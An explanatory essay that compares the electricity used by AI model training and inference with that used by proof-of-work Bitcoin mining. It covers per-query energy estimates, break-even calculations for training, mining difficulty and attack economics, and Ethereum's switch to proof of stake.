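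Some adaptations use hardly any energy. *TerraNova* (2026) describes a foundation model that trained on a single H100 chip for 327 hours and used about 128 kWh. Adapting it to predict a new variable takes seconds to minutes on a laptop. If each adaptation drew 100 watts for five minutes, about 15,000 of them would use as much energy as the training.

A general model can also cancel the energy it saved in training by using more for each query. Luccioni and colleagues found that a small BERT-based model emitted 0.32 grams of CO2 equivalent per 1,000 queries when classifying text, while BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams on the same kind of task. At the carbon intensity they give for the local grid, the difference is about 0.015 Wh per query. Even if using BLOOMz-7B avoided a full BERT pre-training run, which takes 368 kWh, its extra inference energy would cancel that saving after roughly 25 million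 queries, a number a busy search engine could handle in a day.

### Spending more on training to save on inference

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one, uses more energy at the start to reduce the energy of every later use. Wang and colleagues distilled BERT into a smaller version, DistilBERT. This took 188 kWh, about half the energy of the original pre-training, and nearly halved the energy of each later fine-tuning run.

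The researchers estimate that distillation saves as much energy as it uses after 86 fine-tuning runs on a task like MNLI, or 47,000 on one like RTE. Their measurements support the RTE figure but don't seem to support the MNLI one. Distillation cuts the energy of each MNLI run from 0.938 to 0.481 kWh, so recovering the 188 kWh it uses would take about 410 runs. They also note that distillation is usually meant to make inference more efficient. Each inference saves much less energy than a fine-tuning run, but a popular model performs far more inferences.

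If a method uses extra energy at the start to save energy on each use, dividing the extra energy by the saving per use gives the number of uses needed to break even. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) does the same calculation with money for a system in which a cheap model works from demonstrations produced by an expensive one. Whether a method reaches the break-even point depends on future demand, which the developer has to guess.

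Developers can make the same trade during pre-training by training a small model on far more text than the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts this at about 1,200 times the optimal amount. Alibaba could have used the same computation to train a better model, but that model would have been larger and used more energy per answer. A small model can therefore take a lot of training energy per parameter and still save electricity over its life, provided that enough people use it.

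### Open models and what a download measures

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and adapt the models. This can spread the energy used in one training run across many organisations. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 such models on Hugging Face and found that Alibaba's Qwen family had reached 942 million downloads by March 2026 and Meta's Llama family 476 million. Qwen was also the base for 69% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models counted in February 2026.

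A single model can have many descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. But a descendant isn't necessarily a new application. Of the 18 models made directly from Granite, 13 were quantisations, copies that store the parameters less precisely to save memory. The other five were fine-tuned, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

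Downloads are a poor measure of the number of uses in the formula. Dividing the 27.5 GWh estimated for Llama 3.1 by all 476 million Llama downloads gives 58 Wh each, but this leaves out the training of every other Llama generation. A download may also lead to billions of answers or to none. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy, while bots and automatic software tests download the same files repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses but that the developers of a popular program for running models download automatically in their tests.

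Longpre's team therefore counted only one download per user per day and, for some rankings, excluded downloads of models more than a year old. These filters make popularity easier to compare but don't measure how much anyone ran a model. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the totals provide little information about the largest training runs.

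BLOOMz-7B had been downloaded about 606,000 times by November 2023, so each download would have had to lead to an average of about 980 inferences for the model to reach its break-even count. A program that sorts customer reviews could run that many in an afternoon, but many people who download a model try it a few times and delete it.

### Short lives and duplicated training

The case for reuse is weaker when a model has a short life. Suppose a model that took 310 GWh to train answers a billion short queries a day, but its developer replaces it after six months. By then, inference will have used about 55 GWh, and training will account for 85% of the total. The training energy will come to 1.7 Wh per answer, more than five times the 0.3 Wh needed to produce the answer itself.

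Lifetimes of about this length are realistic. Longpre and colleagues observe that better or more efficient versions of a model typically appear well within a year. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's Llama models handled 37% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in January 2025 and none a year later. The data cover only each month's ten busiest open models, so Llama may still have had some traffic, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users. Llama models were also still the basis for about a tenth of new adaptations during the same period. Still, a model can lose most of its traffic on a busy service within a year.

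The energy used to develop one model can reduce the energy needed to train later ones. Gwern gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After many months of changes to the design and the game, OpenAI trained a second version from scratch. It needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the final version of the first. The experiments behind the first system reduced the training the second one needed, so attributing all their energy to the first would overstate its energy per use. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because developers have tended to use such savings for larger training runs.

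Duplicated training is a harder objection to answer. If ten companies each spend 310 GWh training a similar model and their models answer a trillion queries in total, training uses 3.1 Wh per query, ten times as much as if one model answered them all. Copying a rival doesn't remove much of this duplication because, as Epoch AI points out, companies that are catching up still have to run many experiments of their own. Competition may bring benefits that justify the extra energy, but a calculation for one successful model leaves out the energy used to train its rivals.

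Such a calculation also leaves out the models that hardly anyone used. Of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face that Longpre and colleagues examined, more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads each. Most of these are probably small adaptations that took little energy to train, so their number is a poor guide to the electricity wasted on them. A few large, unsuccessful models would matter more. A fair average for the whole field would divide the energy of training all models, including the little-used ones, by all uses.

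The number of uses depends partly on what a company chooses to count. It could count prompts, people or completed tasks, and could include automatic summaries that nobody reads. Models also do a growing amount of work to train other models. Generating attempts at problems during reinforcement learning took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Morrison and colleagues describe this computation as functionally identical to large-scale inference. Those attempts could be counted as uses of the existing model or as part of the energy of training the new one. Counting them as both would make the existing model appear more heavily used, but would count the same electricity twice.

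A new release doesn't always require a new pre-training run, which is the best reply to the objection about short lives. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek V3, which it had already released. The two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one for following instructions and one for reasoning at length, share a base that took 1,515 MWh to train. The final runs that turned the base into the instruction model took 5.7 MWh, and those for the reasoning model took 98 MWh. Training each version from scratch would have used almost twice as much energy. Where releases share a base, the base's energy should be divided over the uses of all of them, and its life should be counted until the last one goes out of service.

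But reuse saves less once trial runs are included. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, including its trial runs, took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, roughly as many as the final runs for both of the family's base models. That comparison leaves out the base models' own trial runs, which accounted for about two thirds of all pre-training computation. If later stages of training keep growing, reusing a base model will save a smaller share of the energy needed for a new one. Companies with closed models rarely disclose which releases share a base, so outsiders often can't tell whether a new version took another 300 GWh to train or a small fraction of that.

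## How much energy each use of a finished model takes

The break-even counts for Grok 4 were calculated assuming 0.3 Wh for a short query and 50 Wh for a long agent task. Published estimates support both numbers, which differ mainly because of how much text the model reads and writes. A chatbot answers a typical question in a few hundred words, while an agent may read whole documents and write thousands of words that the user never sees.

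### Where the electricity goes

A language model handles a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt, and the chip can process many tokens at once. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Decoding uses the chip inefficiently because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, which leaves most of its arithmetic circuits idle during the fetch.

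Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means processing many people's requests together so that each fetch from memory serves all of them. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmark results of about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. Batching probably explains much of the difference, since some benchmarks run requests one at a time. Larger batches save more electricity but make each person wait longer, which limits how large a company can make them.

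Even with batching, the chips do far less arithmetic than they could. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes they reach 10% of their peak speed in inference, compared with 30–50% in training. Market prices give a rough check. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at full speed, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents to produce, but companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made little profit, their chips were running at well under a tenth of peak speed. Power use doesn't fall in proportion to speed. Epoch AI assumes the servers still draw about 70% of their maximum power.

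Besides the AI chips, a service needs power for ordinary processors and memory, spare machines for surges in traffic, and cooling. Estimates that leave these out can be half the true figure.

### Estimates for a short text prompt

The most complete measurement comes from Google, where Elsworth and colleagues work. They recorded the power drawn by the machines serving the Gemini chatbot, including those running small supporting models for jobs such as routing prompts. They then added the data centres' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they report 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt:

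- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for ordinary processors and memory
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overhead

The 0.24 Wh figure excludes the energy used for training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device. It would have been 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts can underestimate total electricity use. A small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because these prompts barely affect it. If 90 of every 100 prompts took 0.24 Wh and the other ten took 5 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.72 Wh, so an estimate based on the median would miss two thirds of the electricity.

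The reported median is the average energy per prompt for whichever model served the middle prompt, not the energy of that prompt itself. The team calculated an average for each model and ranked the models to find it. This complicates the paper's finding that the median fell 33-fold in a year, because the figure drops if Google moves the middle prompt from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become more efficient. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to model improvements, including smaller models such as Gemini Flash, but it doesn't separate out the effect of using smaller models.

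Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. An average is more useful than a median for working out totals, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman didn't explain what the number covered or how OpenAI arrived at it.

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 0.3 Wh from outside, for a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model:

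- 100 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) × 2 calculations × 500 tokens = 100 trillion calculations
- ÷ 989 trillion calculations a second, the H100's peak = 0.1 seconds
- ÷ 10% utilisation = about 1 second
- × 1,500 W per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, × 70% = 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh

OpenAI has never disclosed the number of parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that other reasonable inputs would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Epoch AI tried to err on the high side. For example, it assumed answers of 500 tokens, about twice the average length in one large collection of chats.

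An older but still popular figure, 3 Wh, comes from de Vries in 2023. It is based on an assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, on older chips running at full power. Those lengths are unrealistically long for an ordinary chat but modest for an agent.

Microsoft Research estimated in a 2026 study in the journal *Joule* that the median query uses 0.31 Wh, according to a summary by the company IntuitionLabs. This is close to the other figures, which is somewhat reassuring because Google measured real traffic while Microsoft and Epoch AI relied on assumptions about hardware and text length. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot is higher, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the others leave out.

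### Long inputs, hidden reasoning and agents

Queries with long inputs take much more energy. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for a GPT-4o query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages. At the shorter length, processing an input token takes a little over a third as much electricity as generating an output token. Ten times as much input takes about 16 times the energy because the model compares each token with those before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The service can store the results of this processing so that further questions about the same document take less energy. Better algorithms could also reduce the energy needed for very long inputs.

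Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user often sees only the answer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) says that the graphics chips running one open model with 70 billion parameters used 0.05 Wh for a text query with reasoning switched off and 7.6 Wh with it switched on, about 150 times as much. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) describes a smaller jump in the *Joule* study, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, for a response about 15 times as long. That is a 13-fold rise in energy, almost in proportion to length.

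An agent multiplies this energy use because it calls the model many times for one request and feeds much of the earlier material back in at each step. The IEA estimates that a standard agent request uses 1.1 Wh and one with reasoning uses about 50 Wh, again counting only the graphics chips.

The IEA estimated these two numbers by scaling up the results for the same 70-billion-parameter model to a task with four to six successive calls, not by measuring an agent at work. It describes the results as indicative of the order of magnitude. They could be too low because, as Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the whole facility could use up to twice as much as the graphics chips alone. They could also be too high, since the underlying benchmark didn't use all the efficiencies of a commercial service. Four to six calls is a short job for an agent, and a long programming task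 could take far more.

| Use | Energy | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Chips, servers, idle machines and overhead, measured | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Altman |
| Typical GPT-4o query | 0.3 Wh | Chips, servers and overhead, estimated | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 tokens of input | 2.5 Wh | Same | Epoch AI |
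| GPT-4o, 100,000 tokens of input | 40 Wh | Same | Epoch AI |
| Text query, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 Wh | Graphics chips only, measured | IEA |
| Same model with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | Graphics chips only, measured | IEA |
| Standard agent request | 1.1 Wh | Graphics chips only, scaled up | IEA |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh | Graphics chips only, scaled up | IEA |

*AI's energy tax was already concerning* (Pal, 2026) reports that a 2026 study from KAIST, a South Korean university, also found a large gap, with agents using over a hundred times as much energy as conventional AI. The IEA estimates that a high-resolution image takes perhaps ten times as much energy as a short text query, and a video takes hundreds to thousands of times as much.

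A person who asks a chatbot a hundred ordinary questions uses about 30 Wh, by Ritchie's calculation. Someone who runs four reasoning-agent tasks an hour for six hours, at 100 Wh per task including the facility's overhead, uses 2.4 kWh, about 80 times as much. That is about one tumble-dryer cycle, or 7% of the electricity the United States uses per person each day, including industry and offices.

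The figures from Google and OpenAI cover chatbot prompts and date from 2025, so they are of little use for estimating the energy used by today's agents. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a 2026 tool, estimates the energy use of closed models by matching them with open ones of similar performance. It draws on more than 2,400 test runs on open models and covers both chat and agent sessions. But it assigns every model the same number of tokens, so it doesn't capture the extra energy used by a model that writes more than others to finish the same job.

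### Training compared with inference

Hannah Ritchie judges in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) that inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity use. Her evidence is that training Grok 4 took an estimated 0.31 TWh, about 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

One final run understates training's share, however, because several developers were training large models at the time and each also ran many experiments. If training Grok 4 used 1.5 TWh, including experiments and failed runs, that would be about 1% of the 155 TWh. Twenty projects of that size would use nearly a fifth of it.

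A similar calculation makes chatbots look negligible too. The IEA considers a hypothetical 10 billion text queries a day, four times ChatGPT's reported traffic in mid-2025, at a generous 1 Wh each. These would use about 3.65 TWh a year, roughly 2% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Ritchie calls this the "missing" energy puzzle and suspects that much of the rest goes to AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. The IEA lists large-scale training among the possible explanations, but it also says in the same report that the balance has "shifted decisively" to inference, and it gives no figures for the split.

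The same puzzle arises at OpenAI. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day would need a steady 35 MW. OpenAI had about 600 MW of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1,900 MW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ordinary prompts would have needed about 6% of the smaller figure. Capacity isn't the same as power drawn, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The rest of the capacity must have gone to research, business customers, images, longer tasks and spare machines, unless the average query took much more than 0.34 Wh.

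The best evidence on the split is how much developers spend on each kind of computing. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving more to research and development in 2024. For three other companies, Epoch AI has collected spending in dollars:

| Developer | Period | Research and development | Inference | Inference share |
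|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese companies' numbers come from their stock-market filings. Anthropic's come from press reports, and Epoch AI worked out the inference part from a reported profit margin, so that part is less certain. None of the four companies clearly spent more on inference than on research and development. Inference probably accounts for a somewhat larger share of energy than of spending, because research chips sit idle more often.

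These companies don't represent the whole sector. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs finished models inside other companies' products, though nobody has published a breakdown. If the five developers use 45% of AI's electricity and split it evenly between training and inference, while everyone else uses a fifth of theirs for training, inference takes about two thirds of the total. Ritchie's judgement is plausible for the sector, but training and the research around it could easily account for a third of AI's electricity.

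### Why a fall in price is not an equal fall in energy

David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a fall of five to ten times a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. These declines can't be read as equal savings in electricity, because electricity is only a small part of the price. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour draws roughly 1,050 W, including its share of the server and cooling. At 14 cents per kWh, that is about 15 cents of electricity an hour, or 7% of the rent. If the rent halves, answers can become much cheaper while using the same amount of electricity.

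Competition can have the same effect. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* points out that some of the fall in prices may come from companies cutting their margins, which can't continue once prices approach costs.

Estimates of technical progress suggest a slower fall in energy. Leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year, according to the IEA, and the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Together, these gains would cut energy use roughly fourfold each year. The eight-month figure comes from research on training, so it only roughly applies to inference, and the calculation omits gains from batching and fuller use of machines.

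Google's 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt in a year is much faster than that, and faster than the fall in prices. But Google's figure covers whichever model served the median prompt, while the price studies hold performance constant. The energy needed for a fixed level of performance is certainly falling, probably several-fold a year, but the rate can't be determined from the 13-fold price trend.

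People who always move to the newest model may see no saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of older levels of performance fell, the price of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. This figure also measures price rather than energy, and part of the price may be profit, but larger models and longer reasoning do use more electricity.

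## Why proof-of-work mining uses energy continuously

An AI service uses more electricity when people use it more, but Bitcoin's electricity use depends mainly on how much miners can earn and very little on how many payments they process. If everyone stopped sending payments and the price of a bitcoin stayed the same, miners would use almost as much electricity as before.

### How miners add a block

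Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, an economist's critique of cryptocurrencies, describes the steps that lead to a new block:

1. A miner picks one or two thousand payments from a public list of those waiting. Each needs a valid digital signature from a payer who has the money.
2. The miner adds the hash of the previous block. A hash is a string of 64 characters that a standard formula, SHA-256, calculates from any data. It looks random, and the smallest change in the data changes it completely.
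3. The miner adds an arbitrary number, the nonce, and calculates the hash of the whole new block.
4. The miner compares this hash, read as a number, with a target. Only a hash below the target wins, which in practice means one that starts with a long row of zeros.
5. If the hash is too high, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. If it is low enough, the miner publishes the block and everyone starts on the next one.

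The hash of one block from January 2024 starts with 19 zeros, and the chance of that on a single guess is about 1 in 75 billion trillion. Other miners can check a winning block almost instantly, because they only have to calculate its hash once. The winner receives newly created bitcoins, 3.125 per block since April 2024, plus the fees payers attached.

Nobody knows a faster method than guessing, and a failed guess doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed. The time between blocks therefore varies widely. On 26 November 2026 the network went 98 minutes without a block, as the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). With blocks ten minutes apart on average, chance alone should produce a gap that long about once every four months.

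A miner who has been guessing for a week is no closer to winning than one who has just started, whereas each step in training a model starts from the parameters that the previous step improved.

### Difficulty and the cost of rewriting history

Extra machines speed Bitcoin up only briefly. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the difficulty, which determines how low the target is:

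new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 days ÷ days the last 2,016 blocks took

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a recent example. The 2,016 blocks up to 27 November took 13.0 days, an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds each, so difficulty rose by 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. The network's hashrate, the number of guesses it makes each second, had averaged 1,038 exahashes (1,038 billion billion guesses). At the new difficulty, a block takes an average of about 6 × 10^23 guesses, which the network would make in ten minutes at that hashrate. If miners doubled the number of machines, each block would soon take twice as many guesses and still arrive after ten minutes on average.

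The chain of hashes also makes old records hard to change. Altering a payment changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Correcting the stored hash changes that block's hash too, and so on through every later block. An attacker would have to redo the work for all of these blocks and overtake the honest miners, who keep adding more, because the network accepts the chain with the most work.

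If an attacker has A times the computing power of all the honest miners and starts d blocks behind, catching up takes d ÷ (A − 1) block intervals on average. An attacker with twice the honest miners' power needs about an hour to undo six blocks and does twelve blocks' worth of work in that time. An attacker with less power than the honest miners falls further behind and could catch up only through luck.

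Past mining still helps protect the record because it adds to the work an attacker must redo. But this protection lasts only while honest miners keep working. If they all stopped, an attacker with modest equipment would have unlimited time to catch up.

### The spending limit

Anyone can start or stop mining, which ties the amount spent on it to the income it brings. Budish writes this as a zero-profit condition:

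N × c = p

N is the number of units of computing power running, c is the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and p is the income from a block. If the total cost, Nc, is below p, mining is profitable and more machines join. If it is above p, some miners lose money and leave. Budish cites a study by Prat and Walter (2021) that found the Bitcoin market behaves roughly like this, with some complications because equipment takes time to adjust.

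The cost c includes the machines as well as their electricity, so the electricity bill alone must be smaller than p in the long run. Dividing miners' yearly income by the price of electricity gives a ceiling on the energy they can afford:

- 3.125 bitcoins × 144 blocks a day × 365 days = 164,250 bitcoins a year
- plus 0.61% for fees, the rate in late November 2026 = about 165,250 bitcoins
- × $59,864, the price on 27 November = $9.9 billion
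- ÷ $0.05 per kWh = 198 TWh a year, a steady 22.6 GW

This figure is a ceiling rather than an estimate of Bitcoin's actual use, because miners also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff. If electricity cost $0.10 per kWh, the ceiling would be 99 TWh. The ceiling also changes with the price of bitcoin. The original calculation gives 269 TWh at the 29 October price of $81,287, so the ceiling fell by about 70 TWh in the following four weeks. Miners can exceed the ceiling for a while if they have cash and expect the price to recover, but not for years.

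The same arithmetic determines which machines are worth running. After the November reset, a petahash a second of computing power (a thousandth of an exahash a second) earned about $26 a day. At $0.05 per kWh, that buys 522 kWh, or a steady 21.8 kW. A machine that draws more than 21.8 kW per petahash a second therefore loses money on electricity alone. When income falls, the least efficient machines shut down first, so electricity use should fall by a larger percentage than hashrate.

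### Why better machines save little energy

The ceiling doesn't depend on how efficient the machines are. Suppose every miner received machines that made twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour. At the old hashrate, electricity use would halve while income stayed the same, so mining would become very profitable. Miners would then add machines until costs rose to match income. Hashrate would roughly double, and most of the electricity saving would disappear.

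Something like this has happened repeatedly. Miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, then to reprogrammable chips, and from 2013 to chips built only for mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Budish reports that in the years before the 2024 paper, miners made about 200 exahashes, or guesses, a second for an average income of $250,000 a block. In late November 2026 they made 1,038 exahashes a second, about five times as many, for about $188,000 a block, three quarters of the earlier income.

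More efficient mining machines can still save some electricity. If they are expensive, miners spend more of their income on equipment and have less left for electricity. Replacing old machines also takes time. But a mining chip that halves the energy per guess won't halve Bitcoin's electricity use, just as more efficient AI chips haven't reduced the energy used by the largest training runs.

### Why security needs continuing expenditure

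Miners' spending is what makes an attack expensive. The standard attack is a double spend, in which someone pays with bitcoins, receives the goods or another currency, and then publishes a longer chain that leaves the payment out. Budish compares the cost of this with the gain:

A × N × c × t > V

Here t is the length of the attack, measured in blocks, and V is what the attacker could gain. Honest miners spend N × c on each block, which by the zero-profit condition equals p. Substituting gives

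p > V ÷ (A × t)

The income from every block must therefore stay large compared with the value of an attack for as long as there is something to steal. Budish calls this kind of trust "memoryless" because its strength at any moment depends on the computing power in use then.

An attacker with twice the honest miners' computing power who undoes six blocks must do twelve blocks' worth of work, which costs about $2.3 million at $188,000 a block. To make the same attack unprofitable when $1 billion is at stake, miners would have to receive more than $83 million per block, or about $4.4 trillion a year. The required spending rises in proportion to the amount at stake. The attacker would also collect the rewards for the replacement blocks, and Budish finds that under ideal conditions these cover the whole cost of the attack.

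Traditional security is cheaper than proof of work because it can share and reuse resources. One police force protects many banks, and the threat of prison deters crime without requiring a trial each time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a similar complaint about proof of work in 2016, writing that "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio".

Yet nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin in this way, although attackers have hit smaller proof-of-work currencies. Budish attributes this to Bitcoin's machines being useless for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's own machines would lose their value too, which could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive than the running costs alone. This is plausible, but it means that Bitcoin's safety depends partly on an attack being able to destroy confidence in it.

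*The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) estimates that mining cost about 0.3% of the value of the payments it secured and concludes that this isn't too much. But it also calculates that an attack that double-spent more than about 1.5% of transaction volume could still have been profitable. Both papers treat the expense as the source of protection and disagree mainly about whether the protection is worth it.

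### Why energy per transaction misleads

A block with 2,000 payments takes the same number of guesses as a block with 1,000, or with none. The average energy per payment is half as high in the 2,000-payment block as in the 1,000-payment block, although miners use the same total energy for both. The 2021 figure of 700 kWh per bitcoin purchase is an average of this kind.

In the long run, a payment slightly increases mining's energy use through its fee. Fees in late November came to about 0.019 bitcoins a block, or $1,150. That is roughly $0.60 to $1.15 per payment if a block holds one or two thousand payments, enough to buy 11 to 23 kWh at $0.05 per kWh. Even if miners spent the whole fee on electricity, it would account for about 0.6% of the average energy per transaction. The true effect is probably smaller, because an extra payment takes another's place when blocks are full.

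Buying and holding bitcoins affects energy use more than sending them does. Strong demand raises the price, which makes the 164,250 new coins issued each year worth more to miners. Total energy is therefore a better measure of Bitcoin's consumption than energy per payment.

### Three tests of the spending limit

If the limit works as described, closing mines in one country should reduce hashrate only until miners elsewhere replace the lost capacity, while a fall in miners' income should reduce it for as long as income stays low.

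China's 2021 ban is the best example of closures. According to the Congressional Research Service, miners left for the United States and other countries, and some kept mining in China illegally. Difficulty was back at its old peak after 253 days, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). The ban had shut down machines, but whoever replaced them could still earn the rewards. The test is imperfect because the price of bitcoin was also changing during those months.

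The halving of 19 April 2024 cut the reward from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoins. At that day's price of $63,844 and $0.05 per kWh, the ceiling on electricity use fell from about 420 TWh a year to 210 TWh. Hashrate later recovered, and by 29 October 2025 difficulty had reached a record 155.97 trillion, equivalent to about 1,116 exahashes a second. The price had risen above $100,000 by then, which made up for most of the lost income, and newer machines made more guesses for the same electricity. A halving sharply lowers the ceiling but doesn't necessarily halve electricity use, especially if miners were already well below the ceiling.

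After that record, miners' income fell, and hashrate fell with it. Difficulty dropped to 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026, 20% below the peak. It rose to 148.36 trillion in October but was still below its record after 374 days, far longer than the recovery took after the Chinese ban. 品傳媒 reports that the analysis firm Glassnode found hashrate about 8% lower in November than a year earlier, the first annual fall since 2021, and attributed the decline to bitcoin's low price. Some operators had also moved their power supply to AI data centres, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

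The weeks around the two November resets show the mechanism up close, and also its limits. The last column is calculated from BTC Mining Markets' figures:

| Date in 2026 | Price of a bitcoin | Difficulty | Daily income per petahash a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | $81,287 | 148.36 trillion | $34.70 |
| 14 November, before the reset | $64,115 | 148.36 trillion | $27.40 |
| 14 November, after the reset | $64,115 | 134.82 trillion | $30.10 |
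| 27 November, before the reset | $59,864 | 134.82 trillion | $28.10 |
| 27 November, after the reset | $59,864 | 145.09 trillion | $26.10 |

Between 29 October and 14 November the price fell by 21%. Consistent with this account, hashrate averaged only 965 exahashes a second, blocks slowed to one every 11 minutes, and the software lowered the difficulty by 9.13%.

Over the next two weeks the price fell further, but hashrate rose to 1,038 exahashes. The lower difficulty had given each machine about 10% more bitcoins for the same work, which may have led miners to switch some machines back on. But machines were still earning less than at the end of October. Part of the change is due to chance, which typically shifts a hashrate estimate by about 2% in either direction over 2,016 blocks. The spending limit explains a year of low hashrate better than it explains changes over two weeks.

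### Ethereum's switch to proof of stake

Ethereum is a large blockchain that uses little electricity because it no longer runs a guessing race. On 15 September 2022, it replaced proof of work with proof of stake in a change called the Merge. The software now chooses who adds the next block according to how many coins each participant has deposited, and participants who break the rules can lose their deposits.

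Before the Merge, when it stopped using proof-of-work mining, Ethereum drew about 2.4 GW. It now draws about 0.90 MW and uses 7.87 GWh a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). The old network used that much energy in a little over three hours. The Cambridge researchers measured the power draw of typical machines at the plug, from a median of 18 W for a home set-up to 152 W for a workstation. They scaled the results up to 8,522 computers at an average of about 105 W. The count covers only computers the researchers could find, but even ten times as many would use less than half a percent of the energy the old network did.

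Ethereum's electricity use has also stayed about the same while the value of the deposits has grown considerably. A higher reward pays for more electricity under proof of work, but under proof of stake it attracts more deposits, and a computer managing a large deposit needs hardly any more power than one managing a small deposit. Little of the cost of security under proof of stake is for electricity, but Budish points out that the economic argument still applies in another form, because participants give up whatever else they could have earned with the money they deposit.

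The Congressional Research Service cites reports that some of Ethereum's former miners moved their machines to other proof-of-work currencies, so energy use across all blockchains fell by somewhat less than Ethereum's own.

Critics say the switch to proof of stake gave up some independence. Influence in a proof-of-stake system belongs to those with the most coins, which the Congressional Research Service says could undermine decentralisation. Newcomers also have to get coins from existing holders, while mining requires only machines and electricity. But mining isn't very decentralised in practice either, because most miners work through large pools and the cheapest electricity is available in only some places.

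Proof of stake also needs stronger assumptions about its participants and network. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) studies whether a blockchain can punish an attacker without harming honest users. Proof of work can't, because the protocol doesn't control the miners' machines. Bitcoin's users could agree to change the hash function after an attack, but that would make honest miners' machines useless along with the attacker's.

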